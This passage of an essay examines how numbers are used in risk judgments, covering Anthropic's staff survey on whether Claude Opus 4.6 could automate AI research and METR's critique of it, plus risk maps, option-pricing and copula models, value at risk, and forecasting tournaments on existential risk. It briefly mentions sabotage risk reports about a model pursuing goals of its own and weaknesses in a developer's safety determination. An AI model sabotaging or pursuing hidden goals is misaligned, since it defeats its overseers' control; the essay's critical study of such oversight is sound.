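The result became simpler from one document to the next. The system card calls the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and places Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". It gives the 11–3–2 split only in its detailed account of the survey. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omits the split and says that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, so someone who read only that report would not learn that almost a third of the respondents had first answered the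 other way. The report grades the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low", but adds that this was harder to rule out than for past models. The two documents do not contradict each other, because the risk report is about models that can automate whole fields of research, which is a much higher bar than replacing one junior employee.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its announcement of the review, METR said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR thought it would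 be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

### What a result of 0 of 16 leaves open

The lowest answer a respondent could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been 0 of 16 whether all sixteen respondents put the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher at 40% or at 1%. A company would have good reason to act differently in those two cases.

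The table shows how little the answers reveal about the group's average probability. The lower figure in each range is the average if everyone held the lowest probability their answer allowed, and the upper figure is the average if everyone held the highest.

| Version of the result | Answers | Possible average |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 below 50%, 5 at 50% or above | About 16% to 66% |
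| Anthropic's summary | 16 below 50% | 0% to just under 50% |
| METR's correction | 15 below 50%, 1 unknown | 0% to about 53% |

The miscounted answer is the most embarrassing of METR's findings, but it raises the upper limit by only about three percentage points. The bigger problem is that, however confident the staff were, the survey could only have shown that their average was under 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

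A 50% cutoff makes sense if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be twenty times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, and the precautions work, the company should take them whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *Claude Opus 4.6*, arguing that a company has to rule out the dangerous level, not just consider it unlikely. He also doubted that the first model to cross the threshold would get many answers above 50%. OpenAI treats a model as above its own thresholds when it cannot rule that out, so under its rule, if everyone on the team put the chance at 40%, that would be a reason for stronger safeguards.

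METR also criticized the survey's wording, though it considered this a minor issue. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter set of safeguards, and began by telling respondents that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table containing the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could tell from this which answer the company expected and what a different answer might lead to. Nobody has measured how much the wording affected the responses.

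Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. This can distort a result even if nobody is pressured. Suppose ten of twenty employees think replacement likely, ten think it unlikely, and two on each side misread the question and give the wrong answer. The errors cancel out, so the count is still a correct ten to ten. If the company checks only the ten "likely" answers, it corrects two mistakes and the count becomes eight to twelve. Both corrections are right, but the count is now less accurate. Checking everyone, or everyone whose answers looked inconsistent, would avoid this. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so it might also have been worth following up with anyone near the top of that range who called replacement unlikely.

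The narrow question also left out part of the original worry. METR pointed out that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. Progress could become dangerously fast if models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while humans chose the direction. Even if all sixteen respondents were right to answer "unlikely", their answers were not evidence against this possibility. METR also thought that Anthropic needed an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. It found the assumption plausible but lacked the expertise to check it for weapons or cybersecurity.

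METR also doubted that the staff could judge the question well, because its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity had made it skeptical that people give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work. It was especially skeptical of predictions about how much more a model could do with better tools when respondents had not used the model for long. If METR was right, finer answer options would show more clearly what people believed without making those beliefs more accurate.

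Finally, Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count against the model. It wrote that it would broadly expect "many affirmative responses" for a model that had crossed the threshold. The survey informed an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the determination together with the chief executive. Mowshowitz asked how many yes answers would have forced the company to act. Anthropic didn't need to specify a number because none of the sixteen answers was yes, and any sensible rule would have given the same result. If five had been yes, it would have had to explain why 31% was not "many".

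### Reasons to accept the decision anyway

Anthropic had reason to contact the five, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view that the model could replace a researcher. Some thought it probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help, and others reported very little benefit from using it. Asking people to clarify such answers is ordinary good practice, and an uncorrected count of 5 in 16 might have been more misleading than the corrected one.

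Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. METR, which had more information than he did, reached a finding more favorable to Anthropic. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, but had no reason to expect that Anthropic had pressed these five strongly. METR had seen only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, so its finding does not rule out pressure.

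METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's risk report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. So Anthropic seems to have reached a correct conclusion with a survey that could not support it. Much of METR's evidence did not exist when Anthropic made the decision, and a company can get evidence from public use only after taking the risk of releasing the model.

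The decision also had smaller practical consequences than the argument over it might suggest. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a standard of protection against theft that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic had earlier committed to writing this case, called a sabotage risk report, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, a few days after the release, and METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) assesses it. Committing to the report in advance was arguably a better way to handle the disagreement than the survey, because people who disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold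 could accept the same precaution without needing a count of zero to justify it.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was much harsher. He called the reliance on a staff survey "crazy" and thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. The policy in force in February 2026 required less, as the two safeguards show, so his complaint applies better to the change in policy. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a more capable model.

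How much agreement the survey produced depends on what happened in the five conversations. Anthropic does not say how many respondents became more pessimistic on reflection and how many corrected a misread answer without changing their opinion of the model. It reports that some respondents believed Opus 4.6 would meet the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding and tools, so some of the disagreement remained after the count. The survey had asked only about modest improvements, a qualification that Anthropic left out of its risk report and that METR expected it to add.

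METR's review also shows how much work it takes to reopen a settled question. Its reviewers had to examine the answer options, the title, the sample, the follow-up and the exact wording of the summary. They began in March and finished at the end of April, long after the release. The changes they expected from Anthropic were a clearer account of the missing answer and the word "modest". The grade of "very low" did not change, partly because METR agreed with it on other grounds.

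### Risk maps and registers in large projects

Researchers have had better access to construction and energy projects than to AI companies, and have watched people use risk scores there for much longer. Managers of these projects often keep a risk register, which is a list of named risks with a score for each, and plot those risks on a risk matrix to make a risk map.

Jordan, Jørgensen and Mitterhofer (2013), in *Performing risk and the project*, studied risk maps in Norwegian petroleum projects that several organizations ran together. According to Soin and Collier's summary in *Risk and Risk Management in Management Accounting and Control*, the maps helped people in different organizations decide between their competing interests, gain confidence in the project and follow its progress. They also helped create commitment to the project and gave it an identity. Jordan and colleagues call the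 maps mediating instruments, meaning roughly that groups with different concerns can use the same object to deal with one another. For example, an oil company and a contractor might disagree about how likely a delay is but still accept a yellow square on the map and a promise to look at it again next month.

Most of these benefits depend on everyone using the same map and treating it as a fair basis for discussion, not on the marks being in the right place. People would presumably stop accepting a map that proved badly wrong, but in a long project this could take years. Jordan, Mitterhofer and Jørgensen (2018) went further in *The interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices*, arguing that matrices are popular much more for their symbolism than for precise measurement. A matrix can make a complex and poorly understood process look simple and manageable.

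A shared score is less useful for settling disputes when its users want different things from it. Themsen (2014), in *Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes*, followed a large program to replace Denmark's railway signals. The government required the program to practice risk management to prevent cost overruns, but did not specify how. The transport ministry wanted to monitor the work more closely because auditors had criticized its earlier monitoring. The finance ministry wanted the program to finish on time and within budget, after an expensive scandal over a new building for the national broadcaster. The project managers mainly wanted a tool for thinking about their own work, so they did not much mind rising risk values, which the finance ministry and the auditors saw as a sign that the program was less certain to meet its goals. A manager who honestly recorded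 a new problem could therefore make the program look worse to its funders.

In the same study, Themsen found that some uncertainties never entered the official record, although people on the project considered them relevant. He calls the accepted entries "pure risks" and the excluded ones "impure risks", and attributes the difference to the technical tools, which defined what could count as an acceptable risk. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies* (2018), written with his supervisor Peter Skærbæk, develops this argument. It describes how risk consultants, acting as experts, helped to draw the boundary, and how some risks dropped out after people had disagreed about them.

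The Danish project settled some disagreements differently from the Opus 4.6 survey, where everyone answered the same question. It dropped the disputed item from the list, and anyone who later added up the scores would have had no sign that it had ever been there. The survey also left out a view that was relevant to the danger. Some Anthropic staff thought that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher if it had much better tools, but the survey question covered only modest improvements over three months.

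Themsen and Skærbæk argue that the exclusions created a false sense of security about the project's objectives. They also found that people kept adjusting the tools over the years to make the framework appear to deliver what it promised, and that the tools shielded the framework from criticism. When a prediction fails, a project team can blame a badly designed form or a poorly defined category and fix it. Sometimes that is the right response, but if every failure leads to a new form, nobody has to ask whether the method can predict anything. The evidence comes from one program, so it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

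Risk registers can leave arguments unresolved. Soin and Collier describe a study by Tekathen and Dechow of enterprise risk management, the practice of collecting risks from a whole company into one system. Its advocates expect it to align the organization and make clear who is accountable for what. Tekathen and Dechow found that it produced awkward, incomplete information that people had to interpret critically, and that complex, unresolved matters moved up to the top of the organization. An executive may have to restart an argument that an engineer considered closed after entering a worry in the register.

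## Useful but inaccurate risk models in finance

The history of options trading in the United States suggests that inaccurate risk models can stay in use even though bankers can check many of their risk figures against the market the next day. *Building a Boundary Object* (Millo and MacKenzie, 2007) follows that history from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, during which a formula for pricing options became the market's standard way to measure risk. The paper concludes that the formula succeeded mainly because it helped people communicate and coordinate, and less because its results were right. The formula failed badly in the crash of October 1987, but regulators extended its use afterwards.

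### What the option model computes

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on or before a fixed date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a model for valuing options. Their idea was to combine the option with just enough shares to cancel its risk.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. A trader buys half a share for $50 and sells one option. If the share rises, the trader has $55 of stock and owes $10 on the option, which leaves $45. If it falls, the half share is worth $45 and the trader owes nothing. The trader ends up with $45 either way, so, ignoring interest, the combination must be worth $45 today. Since the half share costs $50, the option must be worth $5. At any other price, someone could make a riskless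 profit.

The trader doesn't need to know whether the share is more likely to rise or fall, but does need to know how far it could move. If the two possible prices were $120 and $80, the option would be worth $10 by the same reasoning. The full model repeats this calculation over tiny intervals and assumes that share prices follow a lognormal distribution, in which very large moves are extremely rare. Its key input is volatility, the typical size of price movements. Traders can also use the model to measure risk, by calculating how much an option would gain or lose if the share price moved.

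### How the market came to share the model

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, a few weeks before the model appeared in print. From 1975, Black sold weekly sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried on the exchange floor to spot underpriced or overpriced options. Some traders thought using the sheets was cheating. Trading volume grew by more than 500% between 1973 and 1977, and firms that had employed one or two traders now had up to a dozen, who had to avoid undermining one another's trades. Firms began to run the model before trading opened, and staff discussed the results and agreed on a plan for the day. A young trader could cite a calculated price to support a daring idea that a senior partner opposed.

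Large national firms had thousands of positions spread over several cities. They estimated how much the whole portfolio would gain or lose if the market rose or fell by, say, 10% the next day, instead of examining each option separately. To do this, they used the model to calculate the gain or loss on each position and added up the results.

The options clearinghouse guaranteed every trade, so it would have to pay if a trader could not, and it collected deposits called margin to protect itself. From 1977 it set margin by breaking each portfolio into standard types of trade. A complicated portfolio could be broken up in several ways, and every night the clearinghouse had to find the one that gave the lowest charge. When it skipped the hardest cases, traders complained that they were paying for risks they did not have. A clearinghouse executive who was learning option theory from a trader at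 the exchange persuaded the board to pay for a study. For a year the executive's team tested a version of the traders' method, setting margin equal to the worst loss the model calculated. By 1986 the clearinghouse and the traders were both using the model. They still disagreed about how risky particular positions were, but they could now argue in the same terms.

Millo and MacKenzie call the option model a boundary object, something that several groups can use together even though it means different things to each. Traders used it to look for profits, and the clearinghouse used it to protect itself against defaults. The risk maps in Norwegian petroleum projects had a similar role, but the option model also helped each group decide what to buy, sell or charge.

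### The crash and the regulator

The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost a third between the close of trading on October 13, 1987 and the close on October 19, according to the *Brady Report* (1988), the presidential inquiry into the crash. If the model's assumptions were right, some of the price movements should have happened once in a few decades, but they happened several times a day. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a one-day fall of 5% should happen about once in 14,000 years. On October 19 alone, prices on the New York Stock Exchange fell by 21%. Some computer systems displayed prices for options to buy a share that were higher than the price of the share. The formula cannot give such a result from consistent inputs, so part of the failure must have come from the systems around it.

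The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, had not yet accepted the model for its own rule on net capital, the money that brokers must hold to protect their customers. In 1990 and 1991 it tested a model-based system against its existing method, and the model's estimates of daily gains and losses were closer to the actual results. But markets were fairly calm during the test, so the test could not show how the model would perform in another crash. The official who led the examination understood this and told the researchers that "the model is always wrong", because it does not provide enough capital for times of stress. The SEC let firms use the system from 1994 and gave it final approval in 1997.

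Millo and MacKenzie attribute the approval largely to the model's popularity. Nearly everyone in the market already used something like it, and the SEC preferred a method that traders accepted to one that most of them resented. The SEC's *Net Capital Rule* (1997) instead says the change was meant to simplify the rule and reflect the risk in brokers' positions more accurately. The clearinghouse later developed a version for its own margins that assigns much higher probabilities to extreme events, but in late 2002 the SEC's capital rule still relied on the older version.

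Both explanations can be true. The model was bad at crashes but better than the existing method on ordinary days, and the SEC had not designed its capital rule to cover a general crash. The rule also does not rely on the model where the model is weakest. In the current text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the rule sets the size of the price move brokers must assume, and they use an approved model only to calculate the resulting gain or loss. A model that badly underestimates how often large moves happen can still do that calculation reasonably well.

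The evidence for this history comes from SEC documents and interviews with traders, clearinghouse staff and regulators, several of whom asked for anonymity. It is strong evidence of who adopted the model and when, but the account of the SEC's motives depends heavily on one official, interviewed in 2001, about ten years after the tests. Millo and MacKenzie accept that one case cannot show that other risk methods spread in the same way, particularly since this market and its model appeared at almost the same time.

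Their evidence does not separate usefulness from accuracy as clearly as their conclusion suggests. The traders who bought Black's sheets risked their own money on the prices and would have had little reason to keep subscribing if the prices had been worthless. Use of the model also affected its accuracy. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, explain that until 1987 traders treated gaps between the model and the market as opportunities for profit, and that their trades narrowed the gaps, which made the model more accurate. Then a hedging technique based on the model contributed to the violent price movements of the 1987 crash, conditions in which the model failed.

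### Value at risk

Banks later turned the idea of testing a whole portfolio against possible market moves into value at risk, now one of the main risk figures in finance. A trading desk's one-day value at risk at 99% is the loss the desk should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The table gives invented results for two desks over 1,000 trading days.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss on the 990 best days | $2 million | $2 million |
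| Losses on the 10 worst days | $3 million each | $3 million on nine days, $200 million on one |
| Value at risk at 99% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Average loss on the 10 worst days | $3 million | $22.7 million |

Both desks have the same value at risk, although another day like desk B's worst could ruin a small bank. Value at risk marks where the worst 1% of days begins and does not measure how bad those days are. The average in the last row differs between the desks only because the $200 million loss has already happened. A bank that calculated the average a day before that loss would have thought the desks equally safe.

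Managers still had good reasons to want a single figure. A bond desk usually describes its risks in terms of interest rates and a currency desk in terms of exchange rates, so an executive cannot easily tell which is taking more risk. If the bond desk has a value at risk of $4 million and the currency desk $2 million, the executive can compare them each morning and change their limits. This commensuration is easier to justify than grading deaths and damage to democracy on one scale, because both desks already make and lose money in dollars.

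Banks extended the method to lending, fraud and computer failures to calculate economic capital, the amount a bank needs to survive a very bad year. *Enterprise risk management in action* (Mikes, 2005) explains that a bank aiming for an AA credit rating sets this amount at 99.97% confidence, because 0.03% of firms with that rating have historically defaulted each year.

Value at risk and economic capital look equally exact, but a bank can check only value at risk against its own results. In a year of about 250 trading days, a desk's losses should exceed its 99% value at risk on two or three days. If they exceed it on fifteen, the figure is too low. A loss that exceeds economic capital should happen about once in 3,300 years, so no bank has enough results to test that figure.

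### A model its users disliked

Modelers may keep using a model they know is flawed. MacKenzie and Spears studied the Gaussian copula, which banks used to value collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells slices of the pool. Owners of the lowest slice lose money first, and owners of the top slice lose money only if defaults are widespread.

The value of each slice therefore depends on whether borrowers tend to default together. Suppose a pool has two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if both default. The chance of this is 1% if the defaults are independent and 10% if the borrowers always default together. The Gaussian copula estimates the losses on the whole pool from the chances of individual defaults and an assumed correlation.

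For this study and its companion, *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews. To avoid hindsight, they gave most weight to what modelers had told them before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Five modelers gave an opinion of the copula before the crisis, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth admitted that it tended to underestimate extreme events. All five complained that they had to enter a different correlation for each slice to match market prices, even though the model assumes one correlation for the whole pool.

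They kept using it partly because it gave traders a common language. Traders could run the model backwards to turn a price into a correlation. If two of them agreed on a correlation of 12% in the evening, they could work out a fair price the next morning even if the market had moved overnight. The method worked less well than it had with options. Two banks could enter the same correlation and get prices 2% apart because they had programmed the model differently.

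In 2004 J.P. Morgan promoted a simplified version of the model that everyone could run in the same spreadsheet. One person involved hoped that, if everyone agreed on it, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not". Rival banks had commercial reasons to resist it, but accuracy still mattered enough for them to attack it as inaccurate. It never caught on in the United States.

Profit was a stronger reason to keep the copula. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and values it at $95 million. If the accountants accept the valuation, the bank can record a $5 million profit on the first day, and that profit counts toward the trader's bonus that year. Otherwise the bank may have to record $500,000 a year for ten years, and the trader will probably have left long before the end. After Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became stricter about such profits and wanted valuations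 based on observable inputs. In practice, they accepted correlations that banks had calculated from market prices with the copula, which was the standard model. Banks' risk controllers mostly used the same model to judge whether traders had protected their positions against losses.

A trader with a better model would have chosen different hedges, which would have looked wrong to the risk controllers and might have lost money for years while everyone else set prices with the copula. J.P. Morgan's modelers had developed the standard version, but the bank began using it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else used it. More attractive alternatives appeared in the second half of the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that used one.

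Modelers kept using the copula despite repeated failures. On some days in May 2005, after a rating agency downgraded General Motors and Ford, no correlation could reproduce market prices. This happened much more often during the crisis. Modelers responded by changing an assumption about how much creditors recover after a default.

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read Wired article, Salmon (2009) blamed the formula for killing Wall Street. MacKenzie and Spears think this is mostly wrong. They trace the largest losses to CDOs built from mortgage securities, on which Citigroup, AIG, Merrill Lynch and UBS together lost about $115 billion. Rating agencies had assessed these CDOs with related models, assuming modest correlations from very little data, and bankers designed products to exploit the ratings. The modelers who complained about the copula mostly worked in other departments. Many firms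 that dealt in mortgage CDOs relied on the agencies' ratings and did little or no modeling of their own, so modelers' private doubts did not protect them.

### Figures as measurements and figures as prompts

Banks differ in how much authority they give to risk figures. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on 128 interviews conducted at seven banks over about ten years. At four of the banks, senior risk managers treated risk figures as measurements good enough to judge performance by, or were working toward that. At the other three, they treated the figures as rough signs of a trend and relied more on experience and on discussing what might go wrong.

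A bank she calls Fraser Bank belonged to the first group. It calculated economic capital even for tax and computing risks, and used the results in setting pay. When its modelers proposed allocating much more capital to a fast-growing division, the division fought them for two years, and the head of the modeling team left. The replacement came from that division and worked out a new method with the most powerful parts of the bank. The new method didn't change any division's share radically, and everyone approved it. It also allocated capital that the bank had been leaving unallocated in growing amounts, but the final figures depended partly on what the divisions would accept.

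At Goethebank, also a pseudonym, the insurance division's risk meetings included 15 to 30 minutes of quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special issues that nobody could quantify. This left more room for disagreement, but it also delayed action. In 2002 the bank's modelers noticed a worsening trend in the insurance division's share portfolio, but managers acted only after the losses had appeared in the accounts.

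Treating figures as measurements can also narrow what risk managers feel responsible for. After one bank that did this had lost heavily in the crisis, a director in charge of its risk methods told Mikes that suggesting the bank cut its risks was "not my job". Mikes reports significant losses at two banks in this group but does not compare losses across all seven, so her study cannot show which approach is safer. A senior risk manager at a large British bank, quoted in *A return to nuts and bolts*, thought that banks which had handed risk over to mathematicians and computers had lost more. This was an intuition, and it reflected well on the manager's own bank, which had taken the other approach.

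### When a wrong figure still helps

A risk model can misjudge the size of losses and still rank them correctly. Suppose three trading desks could lose $10 million, $6 million and $2 million on a bad day, but a model estimates these losses at $5 million, $3 million and $1 million. A manager who uses the estimates to decide which risk to reduce first will still choose the right desk. But a manager who uses them to decide how much money to set aside for all three losses will reserve $9 million and could need $18 million.

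This defense works best when the errors are similar for every desk, but they often are not. Desks that sell insurance against rare events can have small losses for years and look safer than they are, as desk B did before its worst day. If desk B also earned more than desk A, a manager who compared profit with value at risk would give desk B more money to trade with.

Some practitioners deal with this by using the model for a narrower purpose. Wilmott's *Science in Finance IX* describes a hedge fund that had to price hundreds of options in real time, which left no time to run better models. The fund used a simple model for pricing and relied on worst-case scenarios for extreme risks, and he reports that this worked. VoxEU's *What are risk models good for?* similarly argues that statistical risk models can help inside a firm but are almost useless for extreme outcomes or the collapse of a whole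 financial system.

Millo and MacKenzie later published their study as *The usefulness of inaccurate models*. The title describes the option model better in crashes than on ordinary days, when the model outperformed the method it replaced. The Gaussian copula is the stronger example of a model that people kept using for reasons other than accuracy, because many of its users already thought it was flawed and some had alternatives.

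### What carries over to AI teams

An AI developer could easily become attached to a flawed score, as banks did. Once a capability threshold determines when a model can be released, how the security team protects it and what the company tells regulators, an employee with a better measure would have to persuade several departments to take on the work of switching at once. Outsiders may also see a score without the doubts of the people who produced it, as the firms that relied on credit ratings did.

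Some benefits of shared figures are weaker in AI. Options traders in different firms used the same model, but AI developers each set their own thresholds. And no one can make money by trading when they notice that a company has underestimated the risk of a pandemic, so trading doesn't improve the estimate.

The biggest difference between banks and AI organizations is how often they can check their figures. A bank can compare its daily value at risk with about 250 results a year. An AI team that put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year would expect to wait a century for one, and would have replaced the model it was assessing long before then. The team can check its forecasts of less serious events more easily, but its estimate of catastrophe is more like a bank's economic capital, which also covers losses too rare to check against results.

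The SEC could reasonably accept a model that failed in crashes, because the SEC's rule was meant for ordinary losses and the model handled those better than the old method. But AI developers set their most serious thresholds to prevent rare disasters, so good performance on ordinary days is a much weaker defense of their scores.

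## When numbers make risk judgments more accurate

The best evidence that numbers improve risk judgments comes from forecasting contests, in which people give probabilities for political and economic events and the organizers later check them against what happened. The evidence is strong for questions whose answers become known within a year or two. AI developers face some questions of this kind, but whether AI will cause human extinction is not one of them.

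### How to score a forecast

Suppose two forecasters consider the same ten events. One gives each event a 70% chance, the other calls each one "likely", and seven of them happen. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these events, because the stated probability matches the share that happened.

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. They count an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference and average the results. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, explains that lower scores are better and zero is perfect. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven happen, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each of those seven and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. Someone who always says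 50% gets 0.25.

Nobody can score the second forecaster without deciding what probability "likely" stands for. The score is about 0.23 if it means 55%, but 0.25 if it means 90%, which is no better than always saying 50%. Most published forecasts are vague in this way, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, which tries to score them anyway by inferring a probability from the wording. A forecaster who uses only words can choose the most flattering meaning afterwards, and so may never notice a mistake they keep making.

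A forecaster needs more than good calibration to score well. Suppose 14 of 20 events happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 70% chance is calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another gives ten events a 90% chance, of which nine happen, and the other ten a 50% chance, of which five happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.17, because the forecasts also separate the more likely events from the less likely ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. A team that labels all 20 events "likely" loses that information. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* extends the methods for measuring discrimination separately from calibration.

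### What words lose

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in assessing the plan. General Gray, who had worked on the assessment, thought others had misinterpreted the word and that this was one of the key misunderstandings in the project. Sixteen years later, he was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story from a history of the invasion in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The story shows that a word can mislead senior officials, but not how often this happens.

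Geopolitical forecasts became consistently less accurate when Friedman and colleagues rounded their probabilities to a few categories, including those that US intelligence analysts are told to use. They rescored 888,328 forecasts from a large forecasting tournament as if each forecaster had been able to choose only from those categories. The result is evidence against the view that exact probabilities add only arbitrary detail, which is why many officials and scholars prefer words.

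The loss depends on the scale and the forecaster. The table gives the figures from *Returns to Precision*, slides on the same research. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy in such contests.

| Forecasts rounded to | Loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Loss of accuracy, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Three confidence ratings | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% | 40.4% |
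| Seven unequal steps based on verbal phrases | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The largest figure looks worse than it is, because superforecasters start with scores close to zero. A 2% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 17% raises the score to about 0.03, which is roughly seventy times worse but still good.

For most people, then, a well-designed scale of seven phrases preserves nearly all their accuracy. This result is more favorable to verbal labels than the usual summary of the research, but it applies only when each phrase stands for a definite range of probabilities. AI developers seldom define their labels this way. The lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 covered everything below 50%, which is coarser than any scale in the table. Friedman and colleagues recommend keeping the words and adding numbers to them, which Anthropic could have done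 with almost no effort.

The superforecasters needed more than numbers to be accurate. They came from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a series of contests run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, between 2011 and 2015. Mellers and colleagues attribute the project's success to finding talented people, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best together and combining their forecasts with new algorithms. The project needed scores to know who was talented and whether the training worked.

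The contests had conditions that made this possible. Forecasters answered enough similar questions to distinguish skill from luck. They got the answers quickly enough to learn from them, and the organizers told them how they had done. An AI developer could create the same conditions for some of its forecasts. If it ran 40 evaluations on each of five models a year and asked staff to predict the results, it would have 200 outcomes to score by December and would soon know whose predictions about models to trust.

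### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used these techniques in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate gave probabilities for these risks, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

The organizers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they paid people for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' answers (reciprocal scoring). They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts. The first two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and the last compares AI specialists with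 superforecasters.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists' median forecast was about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of discussion barely changed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. People can do that more comfortably when no result will embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else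 was.

Some participants had a simpler explanation, that written comments were a poor way to argue about something so complicated. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), complained that the organizers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central ones mattered most. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The remaining specialists were also unusual. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes extinction risks very seriously. A better design might have moved the forecasts more. But when the organizers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most still had not changed their minds.

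Astral Codex Ten points out that the groups did give similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, where there was a clear past record to work from. They disagreed about events without precedent. We would expect this pattern if forecasting skill depends on having similar cases to learn from.

Waiting may not settle the dispute about extinction either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and the AI specialists gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, someone who finds the two forecasts equally credible today would then favor the superforecasters' by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

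The probabilities did make the dispute easier to see. If both groups had called the risk "low", they might have thought they agreed. But an organization that wanted one number would have had to choose which group to believe, which it could not do from the numbers alone. The gap was wider in a smaller follow-up with 22 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

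### What the first results showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed much faster than both groups expected. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), shows the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
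|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

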